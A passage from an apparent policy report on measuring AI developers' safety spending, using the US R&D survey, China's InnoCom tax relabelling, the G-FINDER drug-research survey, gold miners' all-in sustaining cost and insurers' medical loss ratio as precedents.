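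If the bureau asked about AI safety in the same way, a developer would count the whole cost of its preference training. Under the icebreaker rule, it could count only the extra cost. Under the nanotechnology agencies' rule, it would have to choose one heading or split the cost between headings.

When the forms come back, the statisticians run several hundred automated checks. About two-thirds test for arithmetic errors and contradictions, and the rest flag unusual answers for an analyst. Staff contact the company about problems and estimate any figures they can't get. NCSES then publishes totals, for example by industry.

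Federal census and tax law keeps each firm's answers confidential. Researchers can apply to study them in secure data centres, and statisticians withhold totals that would reveal one firm's figures. Rivals therefore learn what their industry spends but not what each competitor spends. This confidentiality would also prevent the public from using such a survey to check a pledge like OpenAI's.

### What the checks miss

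The automated checks can catch costs that don't add up, but they can't show whether a project counts as R&D. NCSES puts the sampling error in total domestic R&D for 2023 at only 0.27%, but it produces no figure for measurement error. It lists different interpretations of the definition and different ways of counting staff who work on R&D part time as known causes of measurement error. When a redesigned questionnaire came into use for 2008, the reported number of full-time-equivalent scientists and engineers fell unexpectedly, possibly because the instructions had improved.

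In 2023, some companies changed their reporting practices and removed costs that did not meet the definition of R&D. NCSES says this caused a "meaningful decrease" in the national total compared with what the old practices would have produced, and it will not revise the figures for earlier years. SSTI's *Growth in real business R&D expenditures comes to a halt in 2023*, an article based on the survey, reports that growth after inflation stopped after averaging 8% a year from 2018 to 2022. Stricter reporting may explain part of that halt. A developer that removed costs that did not qualify as safety spending could likewise appear to have cut its safety work, which is a good reason to recalculate earlier years whenever practices change.

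The OECD also suspects that companies are becoming less willing to separate R&D from other technical work. Amazon told the US financial regulator that it does not identify R&D in its accounts because any dividing line would be "imprecise and inconsistent" with how it innovates. AI developers could make the same argument about safety, and it would be partly justified. But Amazon also reports R&D tax credits, which cannot be calculated without separating R&D from other work. The OECD cautions that Amazon's public position may not reflect what it reports to statisticians in confidence.

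### When a tax cut depends on the heading

A company gains little from overstating its R&D in a confidential survey. China's InnoCom programme gives companies a much stronger reason to do so, because those that spend enough of their revenue on R&D can pay a lower tax rate. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much of the reported R&D was real.

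Before 2008, companies of every size had to spend at least 5% of sales on R&D to qualify for a lower tax rate. A reform then set separate thresholds of 6%, 4% and 3% for small, medium and large companies. Companies also had to meet conditions on staff and products, apply for the status and pass a special audit. Those that qualified paid 15% tax on their profits instead of the standard 25%.

A small increase in R&D can greatly reduce the tax bill of a company just below a threshold. For example, a company with sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million might spend 8.7 million, or 2.9% of sales, on R&D. Another 0.3 million of R&D would bring it to 3% and cut its tax bill from 7.5 million to 4.5 million. It could hire more researchers, or it could relabel 0.3 million of office and travel costs as R&D.

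Chen and colleagues first looked for bunching, an unusual number of companies at or just above a threshold. They used tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year, of which about 8% reported any R&D. Small companies bunched at 6%, medium ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which had other tax breaks before 2008, did not bunch until the reform removed those breaks, and then they bunched at 3% too. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the tax cut.

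To estimate the size of the effect, the economists fitted a smooth curve to companies well away from the threshold and used it to predict what those near it would have reported without the programme.

Bunching can't distinguish real research from relabelling, since both bring a company up to the threshold. But Chinese accounting rules place R&D within administrative expenses, next to office salaries, travel and equipment. If companies were moving these costs into R&D, their other administrative expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold, and they did:

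| Company size (annual sales) | Threshold from 2008 | Estimated rise in reported R&D near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 50 million yuan) | 6% of sales | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| Medium (50 to 200 million yuan) | 4% of sales | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Large (over 200 million yuan) | 3% of sales | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

For large companies, the drop was about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. No such drop appeared at the thresholds for companies of other sizes. Chen and colleagues also found no sign that companies understated their sales to raise the ratio, or that they relabelled costs from outside the administrative heading. Inventing expenses would have been difficult, because the tax authority holds invoices from a company's business partners.

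The economists then built a model in which companies choose between real research and relabelling, and fitted it to these patterns. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D on average.

That figure is a share of reported R&D, not of the increase that the tax cut caused, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of the increase was real. It also depends on the model, although the economists report that their main conclusions held up under several checks. The drops in administrative costs are weaker causal evidence than they look, because companies chose whether to take part, and those that did may have differed from the rest. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge innocent explanations, since a company might have cut administrative costs to pay for research, or started reporting research that it had previously counted as administration.

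Still, the drops appear where companies had an incentive to relabel costs, and only in the costs that are easiest to move. I am more confident that companies relabelled a substantial amount than I am in the precise share.

The audits did not prevent this relabelling. When a company moves a travel bill from one heading to another, the invoice is still genuine, and Chen and colleagues note that an auditor may find the change hard to spot. Their simulations suggest that auditing still matters. When companies can relabel costs, a threshold may produce more real research for the money than a tax credit open to everyone, because the government can concentrate its auditors on fewer companies. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so auditors could examine each one closely.

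The estimate of a quarter comes from Chinese manufacturers that stood to gain a large tax cut, so it can't be applied to AI developers, which have different reasons to report a high safety figure. The method is easier to apply, since anyone collecting safety figures could also ask for the costs closest to safety research, which are probably post-training, general evaluation and product reliability. If safety rose from 6% to 10% of research compute while post-training fell from 20% to 16%, the collector would have a reason to ask for the project records.

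## The G-FINDER survey: rival drug companies reporting to a third party

G-FINDER is a yearly survey of spending on research into neglected diseases, such as malaria, tuberculosis and leprosy, which mainly affect people in poorer countries and offer drug companies too small a market. Competing drug companies such as GSK, Novartis and Sanofi have answered it, even though it has no legal force, unlike the law US statisticians can rely on when they ask companies about their research. A third party runs the survey, gathering the companies' figures in confidence and publishing only grouped totals. If competition law permits it, AI developers could set up a similar survey without waiting for a government to act.

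### Who runs it and who answers

Policy Cures created the survey in 2007. In 2016 its team became a separate organisation, Policy Cures Research, which is based in Sydney and now publishes as Impact Global Health. The Gates Foundation has paid for the survey from the start, according to *G-FINDER*, Policy Cures Research's description of the method.

Policy Cures Research sent the first survey to 551 organisations in 43 countries, and now sends it to more than 900 in about 60. Far fewer supply data; WHO's *Distribution of R&D funding flows for neglected diseases* (2019) gives a figure of 197 for 2017. Dividing 197 by 900 would not give a response rate, because the longer mailing list also serves surveys on other health topics. The survey team is confident that it captures most of the money, since the largest funders usually answer and the team follows up with those that don't.

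Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts total spending for 2023 at $4.17 billion, of which companies provided 15%:

| Source of the money, 2023 | Millions of US dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and other public bodies | 2,622 | 63% |
| Foundations and charities | 929 | 22% |
| Multinational drug companies | 541 | 13% |
| Small drug and biotechnology companies | 78 | 2% |
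| Total | 4,170 | 100% |

Survey respondents still decide what to fund. In 2023 the multinational drug companies cut their HIV research spending by 38% and raised their dengue research spending by 68%. The survey team regularly calls for more money and better priorities. AI developers that worry about pressure to spend more might prefer a collector that publishes the figures without campaigning.

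### The grid and the scope rules

Funders enter each grant separately, giving the amount, a short description and the recipient's name. They then choose a disease, a product type and a research stage from fixed lists. For example, a grant to test a malaria vaccine on volunteers goes under malaria, vaccines and clinical development. An older description, Policy Cures' *G-FINDER*, counts 142 product areas across 35 diseases.

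A grid this fine lets readers calculate their own totals. Someone who does not count studies of approved products as research can subtract them. AI developers could get the same benefit from a much smaller grid that sorts spending by type of risk and type of work. A reader who did not consider security work part of safety could then leave it out, and the developers would not have to agree on whether it belongs before they started reporting.

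Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023) lists three conditions for including a disease. It must disproportionately affect people in low- and middle-income countries, there must be a need for new products, and the commercial market must be too small to attract private research. An advisory committee, which began with 17 experts, applies these conditions to individual products as well as to diseases:

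| Research | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia drugs | Excluded, because they have a sufficient commercial market |
| Pneumonia vaccines | Included only for certain strains, vaccine types and age groups |
| Basic research on HIV | Included only if it is specific to low- and middle-income countries |
| Painkillers | Excluded, because nobody can confine their use to poorer countries |
| Ways of delivering existing treatments | Excluded, because the survey covers new products |

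The market condition is an unusual way to handle joint costs. The committee excludes a whole class of products if companies would develop them for profit anyway, so nobody has to judge the motives behind a particular project. A similar rule for AI would exclude most preference training, since customers pay for the results. It would probably also exclude much of the work to protect model weights, since developers would do that in their own interest, even though a theft could harm many other people.

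### Which costs count

Companies don't fund their own research through grants, so they fill in a different form. They enter the number of staff working on the diseases, their salaries and the direct costs of their projects. The survey team's description of its method has no explicit rule on overheads such as rent and head-office staff, though a strict reading of "direct" leaves them out. A company that included part of its rent in its staff costs could therefore report more than a rival for the same work. The gap could be wider for AI developers, because idle chips, electricity and cluster maintenance make up a large part of what an experiment costs.

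The survey team excludes in-kind contributions, such as free use of a laboratory, because they are hard to value and to assign to a disease. It also excludes the cost of capital, which is roughly what investors could have earned by putting their money elsewhere. Under these rules, an AI developer could not count the free access it gives to outside safety researchers. It presumably could not count lost sales as a cost of its safety experiments either.

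G-FINDER counts only money that a funder has paid out. By that standard, OpenAI's July 2023 promise of 20% of its compute would have added nothing when it was made, and only the compute that researchers later received would have counted. This rule is worth copying whatever else the developers decide.

Some projects serve several diseases at once. If a respondent can't assign a grant to one disease, it can report the money under one of several separate headings:

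- general funding for an organisation that works on many diseases
- platform technologies, such as a diagnostic device that could detect several infections
- products against insects and other carriers of more than one disease
- unspecified research, for anything left over

In 2023 these headings held $649 million, or 16% of the total. The totals for individual diseases are therefore somewhat too low, but nobody has to make up a split between diseases. AI developers could likewise report work that serves both safety and capability under its own heading. That heading would probably be larger than G-FINDER's and might well exceed the safety heading, but readers could see how large it was, which they can't do from Anthropic's 6%.

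### Removing double counts and checking entries

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a partnership that develops malaria drugs, and the partnership passes $8 million to a university. All three organisations may answer the survey. Adding up everything they paid out would give $18 million, although only $10 million of new money entered the field. The survey team counts the $10 million and leaves out the $8 million.

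The team also checks these overlapping answers against each other. Software matches what funders say they paid with what recipients say they received, then staff review individual grants and contact both sides about any discrepancy. Staff also check every grant against the scope rules.

This works for the roughly three-quarters of the money that passes from one organisation to another. Company spending is mostly internal, so no recipient can confirm it. Instead, the team compares a company's answers with what it knows about the company's research projects and with the staff and project costs that other companies report. If most companies put the cost of a clinical researcher at around $200,000 a year and another reports $400,000, the team will query the figure and have it corrected.

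The comparison would reveal an inflated salary more easily than an inflated headcount. A company that listed 50 people when only 30 worked on neglected diseases could report normal costs per person. The survey team concedes that it "can only report the data as it is given to us", though it believes any remaining mistakes have only a minor effect overall.

An organization collecting spending data from AI developers would have the same difficulty. It could check a developer's payments to outside testers against the testers' records, but it would still need someone to examine project records inside the company to learn how much compute went to safety.

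Grouping drug companies' figures removes one reason to exaggerate, since a company gets no public credit for an entry readers never see. Companies might therefore report more honestly in a confidential survey, even with weaker checks.

### What grouping hides, and what it gives away

Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2023) lists the companies that answered the survey, but gives their spending only as totals for multinationals and for small companies. It gives spending by governments and foundations under their own names. Readers can see that the Gates Foundation spent $775 million in 2023, but not whether a particular drug company spent $5 million or $100 million, or whether it kept a promise to spend more. They also can't tell whether a rise in the industry total came from many companies or one.

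For AI safety this would be a serious drawback, because investors could not compare two developers and, as with the US research survey, the public could not check whether a developer had kept a pledge.

Grouping also protects companies less when few of them work in an area. Impact Global Health reports that small companies spent $22 million on bacterial pneumonia and meningitis in 2022 and that only two companies provided the money. Either could subtract its own spending from the total and learn roughly what the other had spent.

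There are far fewer leading AI developers than drug companies, so this would happen more often. The collector would have to merge small categories, and the finer the categories, the more of them it would have to hide this way.

Drug companies may also mind such leaks less. By the survey's definition, these diseases lack a market big enough to attract private research, so a rival gains little by learning what a company spends on leprosy. An AI developer's safety work uses the same chips and often the same researchers as its products, so a rival could learn much more from its safety spending. The drug companies' willingness to answer is therefore only weak evidence that AI developers would answer a similar survey.

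### When someone stops answering

Two Indian public funders supplied no figures for 2021. They had provided nearly $64 million the year before, including 98% of research money for leptospirosis and 36% of that for leprosy. Reported global spending fell by $44 million, or 1.1%. Among organisations that answered in both years, it fell by less than $10 million, or 0.2%. The survey team published both declines and declined to analyse the change in leptospirosis funding.

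The distortion can be much larger among companies. Reported spending by small companies rose by 22% in 2023, to $78 million, but only because the total included companies that had not answered the year before. Companies that answered in both years accounted for only $28 million of the total, and their spending fell by nearly half.

Spending can also drop out of the figures when a new company takes over the work. Clinical trials of an antibody treatment for dengue continued in 2023, but the company that had taken them over did not take part in the survey. Reported dengue spending by small companies fell by 88%, largely for that reason. Safety spending could drop out in a similar way if an AI developer moved a safety team into a separate company.

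The team's solution is to compare only organisations that answered in both years. With only a handful of companies, this creates a new problem. In a made-up example, five AI developers report safety spending of $400 million, $300 million, $200 million, $80 million and $20 million, a total of $1 billion. The next year the largest refuses to answer, and the other four each spend 10% more. The reported total falls by 34%, to $660 million.

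The collector would want to add that spending by the remaining four had risen by 10%. But anyone could then work out that those four had spent $600 million the year before, and that the missing developer had spent the other $400 million. The collector would have to either publish a misleading total or reveal one developer's confidential spending. It could avoid this choice by getting all the developers to commit to several years of reporting, or to agree beforehand that a developer's past figures may become public if it leaves.

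### Changes of scope

The survey team reviews the list of diseases every year. It added hepatitis C in 2013, snakebite and hepatitis B in 2018, and scabies in 2020, so part of any long-term rise in the total may come from a longer list. The team warns readers to be careful with comparisons over many years.

The survey can also drop products that attract commercial investment. It has excluded dengue vaccines since 2012 because commercial funding for them had grown strongly. This follows from the market condition, but it means that spending can drop out of the total just as companies become more interested in a problem. If AI developers excluded safety work once customers would pay for it, their reported effort could fall because a safety tool had become a successful product. It would be better to move such work to a separate heading and publish both series for a few years.

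The G-FINDER team adjusts the figures for inflation and converts them to US dollars, so it revises the figures for earlier years in each new edition. AI developers would need to make a similar adjustment for the price of computing, which can change much faster than the price of a laboratory.

Other groups run their own surveys of HIV and tuberculosis research funding, and their totals differ from G-FINDER's. Policy Cures Research says this is mainly because some of them include advocacy, training and studies of how health services operate. It adds that other surveys don't always adjust for inflation and exchange rates. G-FINDER's detailed scope rules make such disagreements fairly easy to trace.

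### Relying on one or two sponsors

The field and the survey both rely heavily on the Gates Foundation. The foundation and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) together provided 62% of the funding the survey recorded for 2023. When the tenth edition came out, Devex, a news site on international development, reported that the survey team had warned about reliance on just two donors. If either donor failed to report, the total would be almost useless. The team reduces this risk by taking data on NIH grants from public databases, but AI developers have no public database of their projects.

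The foundation therefore pays for a survey that measures its own spending. Open Philanthropy, whose spending is also in the survey, has given the survey team general funding too. This is an obvious conflict of interest, though the reports don't read as if the sponsors had softened them. *Smart Decisions* reports that Open Philanthropy's spending on neglected diseases had fallen by more than 90% since 2020, and describes the Gates Foundation's large investment in a tuberculosis vaccine as a gamble that has taken money from other diseases.

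Outsiders can partly check the Gates Foundation's figures, because the team publishes them under the foundation's name and many recipients report the same grants. They could not check the figures of an AI developer that paid for a survey if its spending were published only as part of a group total. If all the developers contributed equally, the collector would depend less on any one of them but would still depend on the industry it was measuring. Funding from a foundation or a government would avoid that problem, though the survey could end if the sponsor lost interest.

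## Gold miners' agreed cost measure

Competing gold producers each publish a common cost figure under their own names, whereas G-FINDER reports drug companies' answers only as part of a total. The gold producers' figure, called the all-in sustaining cost, is an estimate of what a company spends to produce and sell an ounce of gold while keeping its mines going. The World Gold Council, a trade body, worked out the definition with its member companies and published it in June 2013, leaving each company to decide whether to use it.

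### Why "cash cost" lost investors' trust

Before 2013, gold companies mostly advertised their "cash cost", the direct expense of mining and processing ore. The Gold Institute, an earlier trade body, had published a voluntary standard for it in 1996. Almost all North American producers used the standard, according to The Northern Miner, but they could still report costs in three different ways. One investor relations executive told the paper that the figures were "all apples, oranges, pears and plums". The institute closed in 2002.

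Cash cost also left out expenses such as head offices, exploration, new equipment and restoring the land after mining. When the gold price rose, this made the industry look far more profitable than it was. *All-In Sustaining Cost Analysis* (Yapo and Camm, 2017), an academic study, gives figures for Barrick, one of the largest producers. In 2012 Barrick sold gold at an average of $1,669 an ounce and reported a cost of $563, so it appeared to make $1,106 on every ounce, but it lost $538 million that year. Barrick later calculated its 2012 margin on the new measure as $655 an ounce.

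Investors could not tell from gold miners' reported costs where the money had gone. Nick Holland, then chief executive of the South African producer Gold Fields, admitted in 2013 that for decades companies had "disguised our true costs to look better" to investors. The same figures made the companies look more profitable to governments, and Engineering News' *New metrics enhance transparency of gold miners’ cost reporting* reports that companies worried about windfall taxes on profits they weren't making.

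The companies therefore had two reasons to report higher costs, but each still wanted to look cheaper than its rivals. Gold Fields had tried a fuller measure alone in 2008, adding capital spending to cash cost. A company that does this looks expensive beside competitors that still quote the old figure, so it has reason to want them all to switch. The Council began serious work on a common measure in September 2012 and finished in nine months.

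### The measure line by line

The Council's guidance has 24 cost lines and two main totals. The all-in sustaining cost covers current production and the spending needed to maintain it. The all-in cost adds spending on growth. The table groups the lines for an invented company that sells 500,000 ounces a year.

| Cost | Millions of US dollars | Dollars per ounce |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, processing, site management, royalties and refining | 450 | 900 |
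| Less income from copper in the same ore | −50 | −100 |
| **Adjusted operating costs** | **400** | **800** |
| Head office | 30 | 60 |
| Restoring land at working mines | 10 | 20 |
| Exploration to sustain output | 10 | 20 |
| Capital spending to sustain output | 100 | 200 |
| **All-in sustaining cost** | **550** | **1,100** |
| Exploration for growth | 20 | 40 |
| Capital spending on growth | 80 | 160 |
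| **All-in cost** | **650** | **1,300** |

Adjusted operating costs are close to the old cash cost. Capital spending includes digging tunnels and much of the stripping (removing waste rock to reach the ore). The all-in cost also includes any community and permit costs unrelated to current operations. Both totals exclude income tax, interest, takeovers and one-off write-downs.

The additional costs included in all-in sustaining cost can change whether a mine looks profitable. Barrick's Bald Mountain mine in Nevada had a cash cost of $894 an ounce but an all-in sustaining cost of $2,182, well above the gold price, mainly because of stripping waste rock for future production.

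### Sustaining or growth

Separating sustaining spending from growth spending takes the most judgement. Under the 2013 guidance, growth meant new mines, plus "major projects" at existing mines that would "materially increase production". Everything else at an existing mine was sustaining, and companies had to name the projects they treated as growth. Like Anthropic's rule for work that serves safety and capability equally, this default puts doubtful spending in the category that makes the company look worse.

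But the Council did not define "materially". Yapo and Camm, drawing partly on work by the audit firm PwC, found that companies classified exploration in several ways. Newmont, a large US producer, counted exploration to replace the ore it had mined as sustaining, although finding more ore also extends a mine's life and could be counted as growth. Some companies counted exploration as sustaining only if it improved their knowledge of ore they had already found. Others included any exploration within their mining permit's boundary.

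The choice matters because investors mostly watch the all-in sustaining cost. If the invented company moved $25 million of capital spending from sustaining to growth, that figure would fall from $1,100 to $1,050 an ounce, but its all-in cost would stay at $1,300. A reader with both figures could see that the company had saved nothing, which is a strong argument for publishing both. The Council encourages companies to do so, but a year after the launch Engineering News quoted Terry Heymann, a Council director, as saying that far fewer companies reported the all-in cost.

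The World Gold Council revised the guidance in November 2018, effective January 2019. Its *Guidance Note on non-GAAP metrics* explains the new test in a set of questions and answers. A project at an existing mine now counts as growth if the company expects it to add at least 10% to the mine's production, reserves or net present value (today's value of its future cash flows). The project also shouldn't bring in extra net cash within 12 months of starting. More stripping at an existing pit normally still counts as sustaining, unless it will take at least a year and open up more than five years of ore production.

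The revised test is more precise but also covers more projects. Suppose a mine produces 100,000 ounces a year and has 500,000 ounces left. A project that adds 50,000 ounces to its reserves would keep it open for another six months without raising annual output. The company would have struggled to call this a material increase in production under the 2013 wording, at least if "production" meant annual production, but the project reaches the 10% threshold in the 2018 wording. Managers still have to forecast the benefit, and the Council asks them to disclose how they assessed it.

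Holland objected in 2019 that the revision gave companies more freedom to move costs out of the headline figure. Mining Weekly's *Gold Sector's Cost Reporting Misleading And Inconsistent* (2019) reports his claim that companies had classified almost half of their 2018 capital and exploration spending as non-sustaining. World mine supply grew by only 1.8% that year. Growth projects can take years to produce gold, so one slow year doesn't prove that the spending was mislabelled. Companies weren't yet using the revision in 2018, so if Holland was right about the mislabelling, the original wording had already made it possible.

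According to finanzen.at's *Canada gold output jumps 22% as global supply slips* (2026), the bank BMO expects the producers it covers to average $1,795 an ounce in sustaining costs in 2026, and $2,298 once development capital is included. The headline sustaining-cost figure therefore leaves out about $500 an ounce of spending on growth.

### Tying the figure to the audited accounts

The all-in sustaining cost is a "non-GAAP" measure, meaning it falls outside generally accepted accounting principles, the standard rules for company accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Regulation G* (2003) requires companies that publish such measures to show the closest standard figure as well and reconcile the two in numbers. Canadian rules also require a reconciliation. The law firm Cassels lists the all-in sustaining cost among common mining measures that "lack standard meanings".

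A reconciliation starts from the accounts and shows each step to the company's own figure. The invented company's accounts might show a cost of sales of $570 million, including $120 million of depreciation. Removing the depreciation leaves $450 million, and deducting copper income leaves $400 million. The company adds $30 million for head office and $10 million for restoring land. It also adds $10 million of the $30 million of exploration spending in its accounts, and $100 million of the $180 million of capital spending. The result is $550 million.

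An investor can check the $570 million, the $30 million and the $180 million against audited statements, so the company would find it hard to leave out a cost altogether. But standard accounts do not divide capital spending into sustaining and growth, so the $100 million depends on the managers' classification. PwC found in 2014 that companies had no computer system or finance process for tracking sustaining spending.

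In their published answers on *Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, SEC staff warn that a measure can mislead investors even if the company explains every adjustment in detail.

The new measure also differs from accounting cost, by amounts that vary widely between companies. Yapo and Camm compared the two for 13 producers, mostly for 2014. The all-in sustaining cost was higher at five and lower at eight. At Polyus Gold it was $1,394 million, compared with $1,194 million in accounting costs, while at Centerra Gold it was $524 million, compared with $785 million. According to Yapo and Camm, only two of the 13 provided a table reconciling the figures, and they had to work out the accounting cost of the other 11 themselves.

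### How comparable the published figures are

Companies took up the measure quickly. Yapo and Camm write that all the major producers adopted it, though their table has no 2014 figure for Randgold Resources. Randgold's chief executive, Mark Bristow, had called the measure "just jiggery-pokery" and asked why gold companies couldn't use the same accounts as everyone else. The consulting firm SRK is more cautious, writing in *Cost inputs in a mining valuation* that most precious metal companies publish "some version" of the Council's measures.

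The figures for six large producers in 2014, in dollars per ounce, were:

| Company | Cash cost | All-in sustaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eldorado Gold | 557 | 779 |
| Barrick | 598 | 864 |
| Goldcorp | 668 | 949 |
| Kinross | 720 | 973 |
| Newmont | 706 | 1,002 |
| AngloGold Ashanti | 787 | 1,026 |

Switching from cash cost to the agreed measure moved none of the ten companies that Yapo and Camm ranked for 2014 by more than one place, although a few had moved by four places in the 2013 figures. Cash cost would often have been enough for an investor who only wanted to find the cheapest producer, but not for one who wanted to know whether a company made money.

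The ranking may partly reflect how companies classify their spending. In 2014 Newmont included all $320 million of its spending on exploration and advanced projects in its all-in sustaining cost, even for projects meant to raise output. Barrick included $20 million of exploration and evaluation costs and left out another $153 million, which it classified as growth. If Newmont had left out the same proportion as Barrick, its cost would have been about $54 an ounce lower, level with Goldcorp's. Newmont and Barrick may have been doing different kinds of exploration, but investors can't tell from the totals.

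Accounting rules cause another difference. A company that reports under US rules has to include stripping at a producing open pit in the cost of its inventory rather than in capital spending. Competitors that report under international rules can count some of it as capital spending, which they may then be able to classify as growth.

Income from other metals can also lower a company's reported gold cost without any change in how it mines gold. In its third-quarter results, Centerra Gold (2026) lowered the full-year cost forecast for one of its mines because of strong copper income. The company sold about $76 million of copper in the quarter, or roughly $1,000 for every ounce of gold. A 10% rise in the copper price would therefore cut its reported gold cost by about $100 an ounce. Royalties raise the reported cost when the gold price rises. Asianet Newsable's *Record Gold Prices Drive Unprecedented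 Miner Profits Despite Cost Hike* (2026) puts the industry's average cost at $1,785 an ounce in the first quarter of 2026, up 16% in a year. Royalties made up 12% of that cost and were 85% higher than a year earlier. On those figures, they account for roughly two-fifths of the increase.

Changing the measure caused some confusion. Milstead (2014), in *How much does it really cost to mine an ounce of gold?*, found that most of the apparent rise in mining costs over the previous few years came from companies quoting the new figure instead of the old one. Barrick, Goldcorp and Newmont dealt with this by recalculating their costs back to 2011.

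### What made agreement easier

Gold sells at much the same price whoever mined it, so a producer that reveals its costs gives its rivals little help in undercutting it. Every producer can also report its costs per ounce. AI developers sell different products at prices they set themselves, and they have no common unit like the ounce. They would have to divide their safety spending by something like research compute, which reveals more about their plans.

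The miners also had a trade body that could draft a definition and later revise it. The Council had 18 members when it wrote the guidance, including most of the companies whose figures investors wanted to compare. Its purpose is to increase demand for gold, so it isn't a neutral standard setter, and it can't punish a company that misapplies the definition. In October 2026 it took the same voluntary approach to a common format for naming the refiners that receive each mine's gold. finanzen.at's *Gold council urges miners to name refiners* (2026) reports that companies may leave out shipment weights, transport routes and other sensitive details. The Frontier Model Forum could draft definitions for AI developers in a similar way.

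Investor pressure probably did more than the Council to keep companies reporting. Gold Fields and AngloGold Ashanti both left the Council to save money, but both still published an all-in sustaining cost for 2014, and Gold Fields stopped publishing its cash cost. Shareholders needed the figure to judge whether a company could survive a fall in the gold price. Safety spending affects an AI developer's profits much less directly, so shareholders may not insist on a comparable figure.

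Finally, the large producers already published audited accounts, so the Council could assign most of its cost lines to the income statement or the cash-flow statement. Among AI developers, Anthropic has only just filed a prospectus, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was still preparing for a share offering.

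## US health insurers and the spending ratio set by law

Gold miners chose their own common cost figure, and no regulator fines a company for a high one. American health insurers must meet a minimum spending ratio defined by federal law. This medical loss ratio is roughly the share of premiums that an insurer spends on its customers' care ("loss" is the industry's word for the claims it pays). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires a ratio of at least 80% for plans sold to individuals and small employers, and at least 85% for large employers' plans. Since 2011, insurers that fall short have had to pay rebates to their policyholders.

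The law therefore controls part of how each insurer divides its spending, which shared reporting categories need not do. But a published spending share can become a target even if nobody intended it to, and the insurers' experience gives some idea of what happens when it does.

### The ratio and the rebate

Leaving aside some adjustments for small insurers, the calculation is:

medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement spending) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

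rebate = (minimum ratio − actual ratio) × (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018), the draft of a 2019 economics journal article, says regulators included quality improvement in the ratio so that the minimum would not discourage insurers from paying for it. An insurer calculates one ratio for all its business in a given state, market and year, so a single plan can fall below the minimum if the others make up for it.

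Suppose an insurer collects $105 million in premiums for individual plans and pays $5 million in taxes and fees, which leaves a base of $100 million. It also spends $2 million on a telephone hotline. Half of the hotline's work is advice on managing illness, which counts as quality improvement, and half is answering questions about bills, which doesn't. The table shows what happens if the insurer reports the whole hotline as quality improvement:

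| Millions of US dollars | Hotline divided correctly | Whole hotline as quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 78 | 78 |
| Quality improvement | 1 | 2 |
| Administration | 13 | 12 |
| Medical loss ratio | 79% | 80% |
| Rebate | 1 | 0 |
| Profit after rebate | 7 | 8 |

The customers get the same care and the same hotline in both columns, but in the second they lose a $1 million rebate.

### What counts as quality improvement

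The current federal rule, in eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*, is meant to prevent this with a definition and 14 exclusions. An activity counts only if the insurer designed it to improve health in objectively measurable ways. It must also be based on medical evidence or accepted good practice. Its primary aim must be better health outcomes, fewer hospital readmissions, patient safety, wellness, or better use of health data.

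The exclusions often separate activities that look much alike:

| Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Checking prescriptions in advance for harmful drug interactions | Reviewing treatment while it is under way or afterwards |
| Coordinating the care of people with chronic diseases | Programmes designed mainly to control costs |
| Rewards paid to members under wellness programmes | The cost of calculating and administering the rewards |
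| Information technology that supports quality work | Upgrades designed mainly to improve claims payment |

The rule also excludes fraud prevention, marketing and the checking of doctors' credentials, although credential checks surely protect some patients. The last exclusion covers everything the rule doesn't expressly include, unless the health secretary approves it. An insurer with an unusual programme must persuade the government before it can count the cost toward the ratio. For AI safety, the same default would keep out a lot of doubtful spending, but also new research methods until somebody approved them.

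Regulators capped one cost that served two purposes. For several years, insurers could count the cost of adopting a new set of diagnosis codes toward the required ratio, but only up to 0.3% of premiums. The codes were also used to process claims. AI developers could similarly limit how much preference training a firm may report as safety spending. A cap would limit how far a generous estimate could raise the total, though it would not make the split between safety and usefulness more accurate.

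For other shared costs, eCFR's *Allocation of expenses* requires insurers to put each expense under one heading, or divide it if parts fit different headings. They should trace a cost directly to an activity where they can. Otherwise they may use studies of how employees spend their time, salary ratios or similar evidence, and must explain why that gives a more accurate result. Companies in the same group must also divide the cost of shared staff and buildings. Each insurer describes its methods in its report and keeps the supporting data in case the government asks for it. The US nanotechnology agencies had no such guidance on dividing costs when GAO audited them.

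In May 2022 the government narrowed the spending that insurers can report under the quality heading. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that improve health care quality* (2013) gives the older wording, which covered "expenditures for activities" that improve health care quality. The current wording covers "expenditures directly related to activities" that do so.

The change in wording matters most for overheads. Suppose 50 of an insurer's 1,000 employees coach people with diabetes. Their salaries count under either wording. Under the older one, the insurer could also have argued that 5% of its head office costs, including rent, the legal department and executives' pay, supported the coaches. If the head office cost $40 million, that would add $2 million to quality improvement spending, twice the amount that removed the rebate in the hotline example. The words "directly related"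 make this argument much harder. AI developers would need a similar rule for idle chips and cluster maintenance.

### What the minimum did to claims and premiums

Congress wanted the minimum to bring premiums down. Cicala and colleagues found that insurers below it mostly complied by paying out more in claims.

They used annual reports that insurers had filed with state regulators from 2005 to 2013, broken down by state and market. They stopped at 2013 because other parts of the Affordable Care Act transformed the individual market in 2014. For each insurer, they averaged the ratio over the five years before the rule, 2006 to 2010. They compared insurers whose average was below the minimum with insurers that already met it. If the rule had no effect, both groups should have continued their earlier trends after 2010.

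The individual market gives the clearest results, from 184 insurers. Insurers below the minimum had fallen short by about 8 percentage points on average. The estimates show how far they moved from the path that earlier trends and the other insurers' experience would predict:

| Year | Medical loss ratio | Claims per person | Premiums per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +6.6 points | +4.8% | −3.6% |
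| 2012 | +8.2 points | +9.5% | −1.0% |
| 2013 | +9.4 points | +11.2% | −0.8% |
| Average effect | +7.3 points | +6.8% | −2.5% |

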